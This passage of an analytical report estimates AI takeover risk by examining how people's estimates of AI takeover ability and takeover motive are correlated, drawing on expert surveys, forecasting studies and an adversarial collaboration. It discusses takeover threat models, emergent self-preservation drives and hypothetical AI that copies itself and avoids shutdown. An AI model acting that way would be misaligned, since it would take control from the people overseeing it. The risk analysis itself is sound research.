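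Byrnes used the Riemann hypothesis to show that a valuable discovery can take a very long time, and the example still holds, since the proof took 167 years. He also said that a hard problem might have an elegant solution, but Claude's proof doesn't look elegant so far. According to Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, Alpöge's attempt at a readable version passed 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". But in late November mathematicians were checking a 900-page draft proof that Alessandro Maria Masullo had written without AI. If it is correct, Claude's proof is far longer than necessary. Today's language models might likewise be a needlessly complicated route to intelligence, though a fact about one theorem is hardly evidence of that.

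The proof counts more against Byrnes's comparison of language models to search engines. In August, Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) described an unreleased version of Claude that failed to prove the hypothesis but improved a longstanding result about it. Alpöge guided the search for the November proof but credited Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026). Search engines don't make suggestions like that, and if language models can do so in mathematics, they might also help to find a better learning method. That could lead to a simple core sooner, but it also makes it more likely that a large AI company would find it, rather than a few people whom nobody is watching.

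It is less clear whether the proof undermines Byrnes's view that language models have a lasting weakness. In early 2026, he admitted that he would probably have underestimated what they could do by then, but he still expected them to struggle more the further they got from their training data. The mathematician Terence Tao had said in March that proving the Riemann hypothesis would almost certainly take a new type of mathematics or a new connection between existing areas. If Claude's proof contains either, language models can do more original work than Byrnes's remarks suggest, but the proof is so long that mathematicians can't yet tell. Byrnes was also mostly thinking of people who spend years building new concepts on top of other new concepts, and a single proof doesn't test whether language models can do that. Williams similarly warns that AI might solve the hardest problems in mathematics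 and still struggle to plan a wedding.

Yudkowsky called the proof of the Riemann hypothesis the "obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI", but it is a warning about ability, not motive. In one of Bostrom's thought experiments, an AI asked to prove the hypothesis turns the solar system into computing hardware to do it. Claude helped to prove it without trying anything of the kind, but that isn't very reassuring, because Claude couldn't have succeeded if it had tried.

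Progress in language models also affects how much a simple core matters for the correlation. Suppose someone thinks there is a 0.3 probability that developers will find a simple core before AI can take over by other means. If developers do find one, this person puts ability at 0.9 and motive at 0.8. If they don't, the person puts motive at 0.3 and ability at 0.4, but raises the ability estimate to 0.8 after seeing what language models can do.

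| | Before the news | After the news |
|---|---|---|
| Ability with a simple core | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Ability without one | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Average ability | 0.55 | 0.83 |
| Average motive | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Ability × motive, from the averages | 0.248 | 0.374 |
| True joint probability | 0.300 | 0.384 |

The news makes takeover more likely but makes the correlation much less important. The true joint probability was 21% higher than the product of the averages before the news. It is only 3% higher afterwards, because AI would probably gain takeover ability with or without a simple core.

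### How well research effort pays off

We might also be unsure how much progress researchers can make with a given amount of work. If small experiments are a reliable guide to how large AI systems behave, researchers can improve AI's abilities quickly, so takeoff is fast. But alignment researchers run small experiments too, and theirs will also be more useful. If small experiments are misleading, both kinds of research are slow. A faster takeoff would therefore tend to go with easier alignment, making the correlation between takeover ability and takeover motive negative.

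If slow takeoff tends to come with hard alignment, and fast takeoff with easy alignment, good and bad luck tend to cancel out. Suppose takeoff is equally likely to be fast or slow, and alignment is equally likely to be easy or hard. Slow takeoff and easy alignment are both good luck. If they are independent, there is a 75% chance of getting at least one and a 25% chance of getting both. If they are perfectly negatively correlated, we always get exactly one. The correlation therefore raises the chance of success from 75% to 100% if one is enough to avoid catastrophe, but lowers it from 25% to zero if we need both. So the same correlation can support optimism or pessimism, depending on how difficult the whole problem is.

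More productive research doesn't necessarily make a takeover motive less likely, though. Suppose takeoff would last four years and alignment researchers would need six years to finish their work. If all research becomes twice as productive, takeoff lasts two years and alignment needs three, so the researchers still run out of time. Governments, armies and power companies also have only half as long to prepare, so the AI's takeover ability has probably increased. To reduce the chance of a takeover motive, the extra productivity has to help alignment research more than it helps research on AI's abilities.

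A simple core could reverse the effect. If someone could find it largely by thinking from first principles, research on AI's abilities would produce enormous gains, but alignment would probably get harder because the new AI would be unlike the systems alignment researchers had been studying. The argument for a negative correlation is therefore most convincing when AI keeps improving by present methods, since capability and alignment researchers then work on the same systems with the same tools.

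### A general factor of doom

People may also connect their estimates without either kind of argument. Heninger (2022), in *Against a General Factor of Doom*, suspects that many people decide how bad the future looks in general and then answer specific questions to match. The suspicion came from a survey of climate experts. Those who expected severe damage and had little confidence in current efforts to limit it were more opposed to geoengineering, such as deliberately cooling the planet. Heninger would have expected them to be more open to it.

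The survey results have other possible explanations. One reader suggested that these experts wanted to cut emissions and saw geoengineering as a competing plan. If so, their answers reflected a view about policy and not just pessimism.

Heninger lists nine questions about AI on which people might make the same mistake. They include how soon AGI will arrive, how fast takeoff will be, how hard it is to teach an AI values, and how hard it is to design and enforce good rules for AI research. Heninger has a vague impression that people's answers are correlated, but no good evidence. A quick check of a few pairs of questions in a survey of machine learning researchers found no obvious correlation. Most of those researchers don't work on AI safety, so this isn't strong evidence against the idea.

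A general mood of this sort causes a different error from ignoring a shared crux. Suppose someone's arguments support estimates of 0.5 for ability and 0.4 for motive, but a gloomy mood adds 0.2 to each. They then multiply 0.7 by 0.6 and get 0.42, more than double the 0.20 that their arguments support. Adjusting for correlation wouldn't fix this, because the separate estimates are already too high. If the person mistook the mood for a real common cause and adjusted upwards, the result would be even more inflated.

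A commenter on Heninger's essay argued that views on timelines, takeoff speed and overall risk should be heavily correlated. If AGI takes an enormous amount of training, it will probably arrive later and more gradually. If it takes less, it will arrive sooner and more suddenly, leaving less time to prepare or correct mistakes. Slow takeoff would also tend to bring AGI sooner, because useful AI would appear earlier and speed up research, but the commenter thought this effect was weaker.

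Someone else suggested that the usual cluster of pessimistic views might rest on a belief that present research will lead to AGI by default and with little warning. This would explain why a person expects short timelines, fast takeoff, difficult alignment and poor coordination together. It doesn't explain why the same people often think that a frightening accident wouldn't change anyone's behaviour, or why they are so sure that somebody would devote substantial resources to AGI even if the world tried seriously to prevent it. A broader belief that it's hard to make anything, whether an AI or a government, serve its intended purpose might explain some of this, but the commenter doubted that it could justify strong correlations between all of these views.

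This suggests that anyone estimating takeover risk should be able to explain separately how a shared crux affects their estimate of ability and their estimate of motive. Byrnes can do this for the simple core, whether or not he is right. But his argument gives no reason to be more pessimistic about other things, such as the competence of governments.

Not every pessimist gives a gloomy answer to every question. One reader of Heninger's essay gave more than a 90% chance of human extinction if nobody solves alignment, but didn't think it would be hard to teach an AI a value system. The reader also thought good rules for AI research would be relatively easy to design but hard to enforce. A general mood wouldn't easily produce that pattern. Heninger suggests an exercise that could help people avoid the mistake, which is choosing a gloomy or a cheerful answer to each of the nine questions at random,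 then trying to imagine a plausible future that fits all of them.

### When two cruxes cancel out

Real arguments for a positive and a negative correlation can both be right. Suppose someone starts with 0.5 for ability and 0.4 for motive. They are unsure about two cruxes, which they consider independent, and give each a credence of 0.5:

- Simple core: if there is one, ability and motive both rise by 0.2. If there isn't, both fall by 0.2.
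- Productive research: if research effort pays off well, ability rises by 0.2 and motive falls by 0.2. If it pays off badly, ability falls by 0.2 and motive rises by 0.2.

The four combinations are equally likely.

| Simple core? | Research pays off well? | Ability | Motive | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.36 |
| Yes | No | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.40 |
| No | Yes | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.00 |
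| No | No | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.04 |
| Average | | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.20 |

The true joint probability is 0.20, the same as the product of 0.5 and 0.4. In the covariance formula, the simple core contributes +0.04 and productive research contributes −0.04, so they cancel out. Learning that AI has takeover ability would leave this person's estimate of motive at 0.4, as if the two were unrelated.

But both cruxes still matter. The joint probability ranges from 0 to 0.40 across the four combinations, mostly because of the simple core. Learning that a simple core exists would raise the person's estimate of takeover risk from 0.20 to 0.38, while learning that it doesn't would lower it to 0.02. Learning whether research pays off well would move the estimate only to 0.18 or 0.22. So someone whose correlations cancel out can safely multiply their two estimates today, but they would still learn a lot about the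 risk by finding out whether a simple core exists.

The cancellation also depends on productive research having the same effect on motive with or without a simple core. Suppose instead that a simple core reverses the effect, so that productive research then raises motive by 0.2 and unproductive research lowers it by 0.2. In the first row of the table, motive becomes 0.8 and the joint probability becomes 0.72. In the second row, motive becomes 0.4 and the joint probability becomes 0.20. Ability and motive still average 0.5 and 0.4, but the overall joint probability is now 0.24, higher than the 0.20 obtained by multiplying the averages.

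## What surveys and forecasting studies show

Heninger had only a vague impression that people who are gloomy about one AI question tend to be gloomy about the others. Surveys and forecasting projects provide better evidence because some include questions close to takeover ability and takeover motive. They measure correlation across people, which isn't what someone needs to combine their own two estimates. But if many thoughtful people's estimates of ability and motive are correlated, one possible reason is a background belief that affects both.

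### Field's survey of AI experts

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts, most of them academic researchers. Field emailed 1,090 people, mainly people who had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and about 10% replied. People already interested in AI risks may have been more likely to reply.

Respondents rated their agreement with nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Field then drew a network that linked two statements if the answers to them had a correlation of at least 0.25 and it was statistically significant (p < 0.05). The network had two clusters. People with the "controllable tool" view tended to agree that future AIs will have no goals of their own, that we can always turn them off, and that people overstate the catastrophic risks. People with the "uncontrollable agent"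 view tended to expect AIs to develop drives for self-preservation and control, and thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe.

A correlation of 0.25 is fairly weak, since one answer accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the other. The p-value rule doesn't exclude anything further, because with this many respondents any correlation of 0.25 would pass it.

The clusters are also a weak test of the link between ability and motive, because they mostly join attitudes to control and risk. Thinking that people overstate catastrophic risks is nearly the same opinion as thinking that researchers needn't worry about them. The link between having no goals and being easy to turn off is also a weak test, even though the first concerns motive and the second partly concerns ability. An AI with no goals has no reason to resist being turned off, however capable it is, so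 someone who accepts the first statement should accept the second whatever they think about ability.

Two of the other statements are more relevant here. One is that existing machine learning methods can produce AGI, which Field defined as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. The other is that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge spontaneously in sufficiently advanced AIs.

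| Statement | Share who agreed | Average, safety researchers | Average, academics | Average, industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |

Safety researchers gave higher answers on both, as we'd expect if beliefs about ability and motive are correlated. But the gap between them and the other groups on self-preservation was only about a third of a point, which could easily be chance in such a small group. Every average that Field gives for safety researchers is a multiple of one-seventh, which suggests that only seven of them answered.

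The statement about existing methods also doesn't appear in Field's network, which includes only the answers with the strongest correlations. So there is little sign that respondents who expected existing methods to produce AGI also tended to expect dangerous drives. AI has improved a great deal since the survey, so respondents might rate that statement differently now.

### Carlsmith's reviewers

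Carlsmith's six premises separate ability from motive better than Field's statements do. Open Philanthropy, his employer at the time, asked for reviews of his report, and *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* collects the 12 that their writers agreed to publish. Ten of the reviewers gave separate figures for Alignment Difficulty, the premise closest to pure motive, and Disempowerment, which mostly concerns ability. They include philosophers, forecasters and people who work on AI.

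| Reviewer | Possibility | Alignment Difficulty | Disempowerment | Overall risk by 2070 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorstad | 75% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.00002% |
| Garfinkel | 30% | 15% | 30% | 0.4% |
| Wallace | 10% | 30% | 75% | 2% |
| Aschenbrenner | 25% | 40% | 20% | 0.5% |
| Tarsney | 55% | 50% | 50% | 3.5% |
| Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 50% | 12% |
| Nanda | 65% | 70% | 64% | 9% |
| Lifland | 65% | 75% | 80% | 30% |
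| Kokotajlo | 77% | 75% | 95% | 65% |
| Anonymous software engineer | 90% | 80% | 90% | 2% |

The rank correlation between reviewers' answers on Alignment Difficulty and Disempowerment is 0.83, where 1 means the reviewers come in the same order on both premises and 0 means the two orders are unrelated. Reviewers who thought alignment was probably hard therefore also tended to think that AI systems would disempower humanity. Adding Soares's figures for the six-premise version raises the correlation to 0.86. Leaving out Thorstad, who gave the lowest answer on both premises, lowers it to 0.76.

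Alignment Difficulty has much weaker correlations with the other premises: 0.60 with Possibility, 0.22 with Incentives, 0.10 with Power-Seeking and 0.07 with Catastrophe (for which Wallace gave no figure). With ten people, a rank correlation must exceed about 0.65 to be unlikely to arise by chance, and only the correlation with Disempowerment does. This is weak evidence against a general factor of doom, since a gloomy mood should have raised the answers to all six premises.

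With only ten reviewers, the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.3 to nearly 1, even if they were a random sample of experts. They weren't, because Open Philanthropy chose whom to ask, and at least one reviewer, an academic economist, declined to publish.

We also can't tell from the figures whether any reviewer thinks ability and motive are correlated across possible worlds. Each reviewer estimated Disempowerment assuming that the earlier premises, including Alignment Difficulty, were true. No reviewer estimated how likely AI systems would be to win if alignment were easy, which we would need for comparison.

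Two reviewers gave reasons to expect a negative correlation. Wallace suspected that understanding an AI's goals is closely connected with understanding how to build an APS system at all. The anonymous engineer thought that developers might need better control over an AI's decisions to make it more capable. If either is right, developers will tend to know how to give AI good goals in the worlds where they manage to build very capable AI. Yet the engineer's answers to Alignment Difficulty and Disempowerment were among the highest in the group, which adds to the positive correlation across people.

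If a shared crux does explain the 0.83, it may be about how competent we expect people to be and have little to do with deep learning. That expectation could easily affect estimates of both whether developers will find alignment hard and whether anyone could stop the resulting systems. Kokotajlo was pessimistic about how well civilisation would respond to dangerous AI and doubted there would be suitable warnings. Aschenbrenner thought correcting bad systems would be relatively easy, with help from other AI systems and from control of computer chips.

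### Good Judgment's superforecasters

The forecasting company Good Judgment later put the same premises to 21 superforecasters. They first worked alone, then questioned each other's views on a shared platform and made their final updates in May 2023. Carlsmith compares their median answers with his own in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*.

| Premise | Carlsmith | Superforecasters |
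|---|---|---|
| Possibility | 65% | 80% |
| Incentives | 80% | 90% |
| Alignment Difficulty | 40% | 58% |
| Power-Seeking | 65% | 25% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 5% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| All six | 5% | 1% |

The superforecasters were more pessimistic than Carlsmith about alignment, but their probability that AI systems would go on to disempower humanity was one-eighth of his. His reviewers showed the opposite pattern. Evidently, someone can think that developers will struggle to give AI good goals and still expect people to contain the damage.

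Multiplying the superforecasters' medians for the six premises gives about 0.2%, but their median direct estimate for all six together was 1%. The median of people's products can differ from the product of their medians even if everyone multiplies correctly, so this gap doesn't by itself show the multiple-stage fallacy. Suppose one forecaster gives two premises probabilities of 40% and 90%, a second gives 50% and 50%, and a third gives 90% and 40%. The median for each premise is 50%, so the product of the medians is 25%, but the forecasters' own products are 36%, 25% and 36%, with a median of 36%. To find out how well the superforecasters conditioned, we'd have to compare each person's direct estimate with the product of that person's estimates for the six premises.

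Carlsmith hasn't moved far towards the superforecasters' views. Their written arguments didn't persuade him much, and he is unsure how much to trust their record on questions about the distant future. He also sees the last premise as largely a matter of philosophy. Still, the results made him somewhat more sceptical of his own view.

### The adversarial collaboration

The Forecasting Research Institute investigated the reasons for disagreements like these in April and May 2023. It ran an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to identify what would change their minds. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe it in full in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, and their article on it, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, appeared in the journal *Risk Analysis* in 2025.

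The 22 participants formed two camps of 11. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts. The concerned camp consisted of AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew a lot about AI. The institute found them mainly through Open Philanthropy and the effective altruism community. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31. The two camps argued online and in video calls, where they had to summarise each other's views. Rosenberg and colleagues found that they could do this well.

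Neither the sceptics' nor the concerned camp's views changed much. The sceptics' median probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 (human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years) rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned camp's fell from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them did so because politicians and the public had begun to take AI more seriously after the release of GPT-4, not because of the sceptics' arguments. Participants in adversarial collaborations on other subjects also give mixed reports. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of the scholars surveyed said somebody's beliefs had shifted, 24% said nobody's had, and 41% said it was complicated.

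The organisers and participants came up with about 250 possible cruxes, usually events that might happen by 2030. For the most promising ones, participants estimated how likely the event was and how likely an existential catastrophe would be if it happened. The researchers could then calculate how much each person's estimate of the risk should change once they learned whether the event had happened, and how far apart two people who disagreed should expect their estimates to be afterwards.

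For at least half the people in each camp, some question was at least 5% to 10% as informative as an oracle that revealed whether AI would cause a catastrophe. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of a concerned participant who puts the chance of catastrophe at 25% and the chance of a certain event at 20%. The participant's estimate of catastrophe would fall to 6.2% if the event happened and rise to 29.7% if it didn't. But a question that changes one person's estimate substantially doesn't necessarily bring it closer to the estimate of someone in the other camp.

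The question expected to reduce disagreement most was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer should narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, or by about 5%. Questions on commonly discussed topics, such as the near-term economic effects of AI, were expected to narrow the gap less.

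A disagreement can be large because people make different predictions about one event. Suppose two people agree that catastrophe is 40% likely if the event happens and 1% likely if it doesn't. If one thinks the event is 90% likely and the other 5%, their estimates of catastrophe are about 36% and 3%, but they will agree completely once they know whether it happened. This is a counterexample to the Forecasting Research Institute's suggestion that if one question could settle a large disagreement, the two sides would probably disagree less already. The institute could have found a crux like this, but it didn't. The camps seem to have disagreed mostly about what the events of the next few years would mean, or about what would come later.

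The two camps also needed different evidence. The concerned camp's best cruxes tended to be about alignment and alignment research, while the sceptics' were about the development of lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power harmfully. In this report's terms, the concerned participants were mostly unsure about motive, while the sceptics wanted to see evidence of both ability and motive. The camps therefore don't seem to be waiting to test the same belief. However, the questions had to be answerable by 2030, and a question such as whether intelligence has a simple core might not be resolved by then.

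Rosenberg and colleagues found that the camps differed on both ability and motive. They disagreed about when AI will far exceed humans, how often AI systems will develop goals that might lead to extinction, whether killing everyone would remain difficult for an advanced AI, and how well society will respond. The concerned camp's median date for AI having as much power over humans as humans have over other species was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. They disagreed much less about whether highly capable AI would arrive. Both camps thought AI that could outperform humans at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work was about 90% likely by 2100.

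We can't infer from these differences that estimates of ability and motive are correlated in the wider population, because the institute's recruitment could have produced them. It looked for sceptics who had given less than a 1% chance of extinction and for concerned people it expected to give more than a 10% chance of existential catastrophe. Suppose people in general put ability and motive at either 90% or 5% each, with no correlation between the two. Those who are high on one and low on the other get an overall risk of 4.5%, so the institute wouldn't recruit them. Those who are high on both get 81%, and those who are low on both get 0.25%. The recruits' two estimates would then be perfectly correlated, despite being uncorrelated in the wider population.

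### Arguments on a podcast

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used interviews from the Lex Fridman podcast, whose guests include many well-known AI researchers and executives, to test whether people disagree about AI risk mainly because they have different values. If they do, learning more about deep learning won't change their estimates much.

They used several language models to break down what each guest said into conclusions and premises, including unstated premises. Two human reviewers checked 200 of these arguments and had no reservations about 196. They then used the models to compare each optimistic argument about existential risk with each pessimistic one, identify the claims that couldn't both be true, and judge which disagreements were roots, meaning they would remain even if the others were resolved.

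| Type of claim | Share of premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Causal (what leads to what) | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecast | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Current fact | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Value | 16.6% | 11.1% |

About two thirds of the root disagreements were causal or predictive, well above the share of such claims in the arguments. The analysis compared more than 9,000 pairs of arguments, but these came from only 87 optimistic and 106 pessimistic conclusions, so they provide much less evidence than 9,000 independent pairs would. The guests also weren't replying to each other, and might have resolved some of the disagreements if they had been.

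Koçak and colleagues compared the views of two computer scientists, Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy. LeCun thinks that gradual development will keep catastrophic risks manageable, while Yampolskiy thinks nobody can guarantee permanent control of a superintelligence. The comparison found three root disagreements. One was whether capability will arrive gradually enough for safety measures to keep pace, and four further disagreements depended on it. So a belief about whether progress will be gradual or come in sharp jumps may well affect several of a person's other beliefs, though this doesn't establish that either man's estimate of AI's motive to take over is among them.

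The optimists' arguments also suggest that beliefs about either ability or motive can be enough to make someone optimistic. On ability, ten speakers argued that there is no credible path to superintelligence in the near future. On motive, optimists argued that AI will lack dangerous drives because people design it, whereas human drives evolved.

### Shared cruxes and shared communities

Even a large, well-measured correlation across people could have causes other than a shared crux. People in the same community may pick up both estimates from the same books and thinkers. Most of Field's safety researchers had taken part in the same fellowship in Cambridge. In the adversarial collaboration, one of the most informative cruxes for each camp was whether that camp's peers would change their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute thinks this is probably because people would take their peers'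 change of mind as a sign of important new evidence, but it may also come from a wish to fit in.

Familiarity with the arguments could have a similar effect. Field found that 15% of people who knew the term "scalable oversight" (supervising AI that is more capable than its supervisors) agreed that we can always turn AIs off, compared with 41% of those who knew it less well. Field suggests that much scepticism comes from not having read the research. But the worry may come before the reading, because people who already worry about AI have more reason to read the research.

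Field also gave each respondent one of four short passages at random. Three warned about dangerous technology, and the fourth was an ordinary news story about AI. None clearly changed people's views. This is weak evidence against Field's suggestion, since only 87 people continued past the passages, about 22 per passage, and a few minutes of reading is a poor substitute for years in a field.

Some people may also give high probabilities to disasters in general. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes the institute's 2022 forecasting tournament, in which participants estimated the risks from nuclear weapons, biological threats and AI. According to the reference site Longterm Wiki, their estimates were highly correlated across these subjects. A belief about deep learning, such as how neural networks generalize, has no obvious bearing on nuclear war, so it can't explain that correlation.

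A better study would ask each person how likely a takeover motive is if AI has takeover ability, and how likely it is if AI lacks it. Someone who gives the same answer to both sees no correlation across possible worlds, even if estimates of ability and motive are correlated across respondents. The researchers could then ask each person to estimate ability and motive again, first assuming that sharp jumps happen and then assuming that they don't. From these estimates and the person's credence in sharp jumps, they could calculate the covariance for that crux.

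People may be bad at imagining how they would react to news, so the study should also give a random half of participants real evidence about the crux. If the crux is whether AI capability will jump sharply, the evidence might be data on how smoothly capability has risen, with nothing about AI systems' goals. All participants would estimate AI takeover ability, takeover motive and an unrelated risk, such as nuclear war, before and after that half sees the evidence.

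| Explanation | Motive if AI has the ability, compared with if it doesn't | After evidence about the crux | Estimate of nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared crux | Different | Ability and motive both change | No particular pattern |
| Shared community or reading | The same | At most one changes | Depends on the community |
| General pessimism | The same | Neither need change | High among people who fear AI |

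The explanations can overlap. A community might spread the belief that capability arrives in jumps, and its members might then correctly infer from it that both ability and motive are more likely. To separate the explanations, researchers would need people from several communities, including some who hold the belief even though most of their community rejects it. They would also need far more than 22 participants, recruited without regard to their overall estimate of the risk.

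AI progress has already made a simpler test possible. Rosenberg and colleagues note that in the 2022 tournament, experts expected AI to win its first gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, and superforecasters in 2035. In July 2026, AFP reported in *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest* that two Chinese companies' systems had achieved perfect scores. Participants who were surprised by this have good reason to raise their estimates of ability. Researchers could ask them whether they have also raised their estimates of motive, and why.
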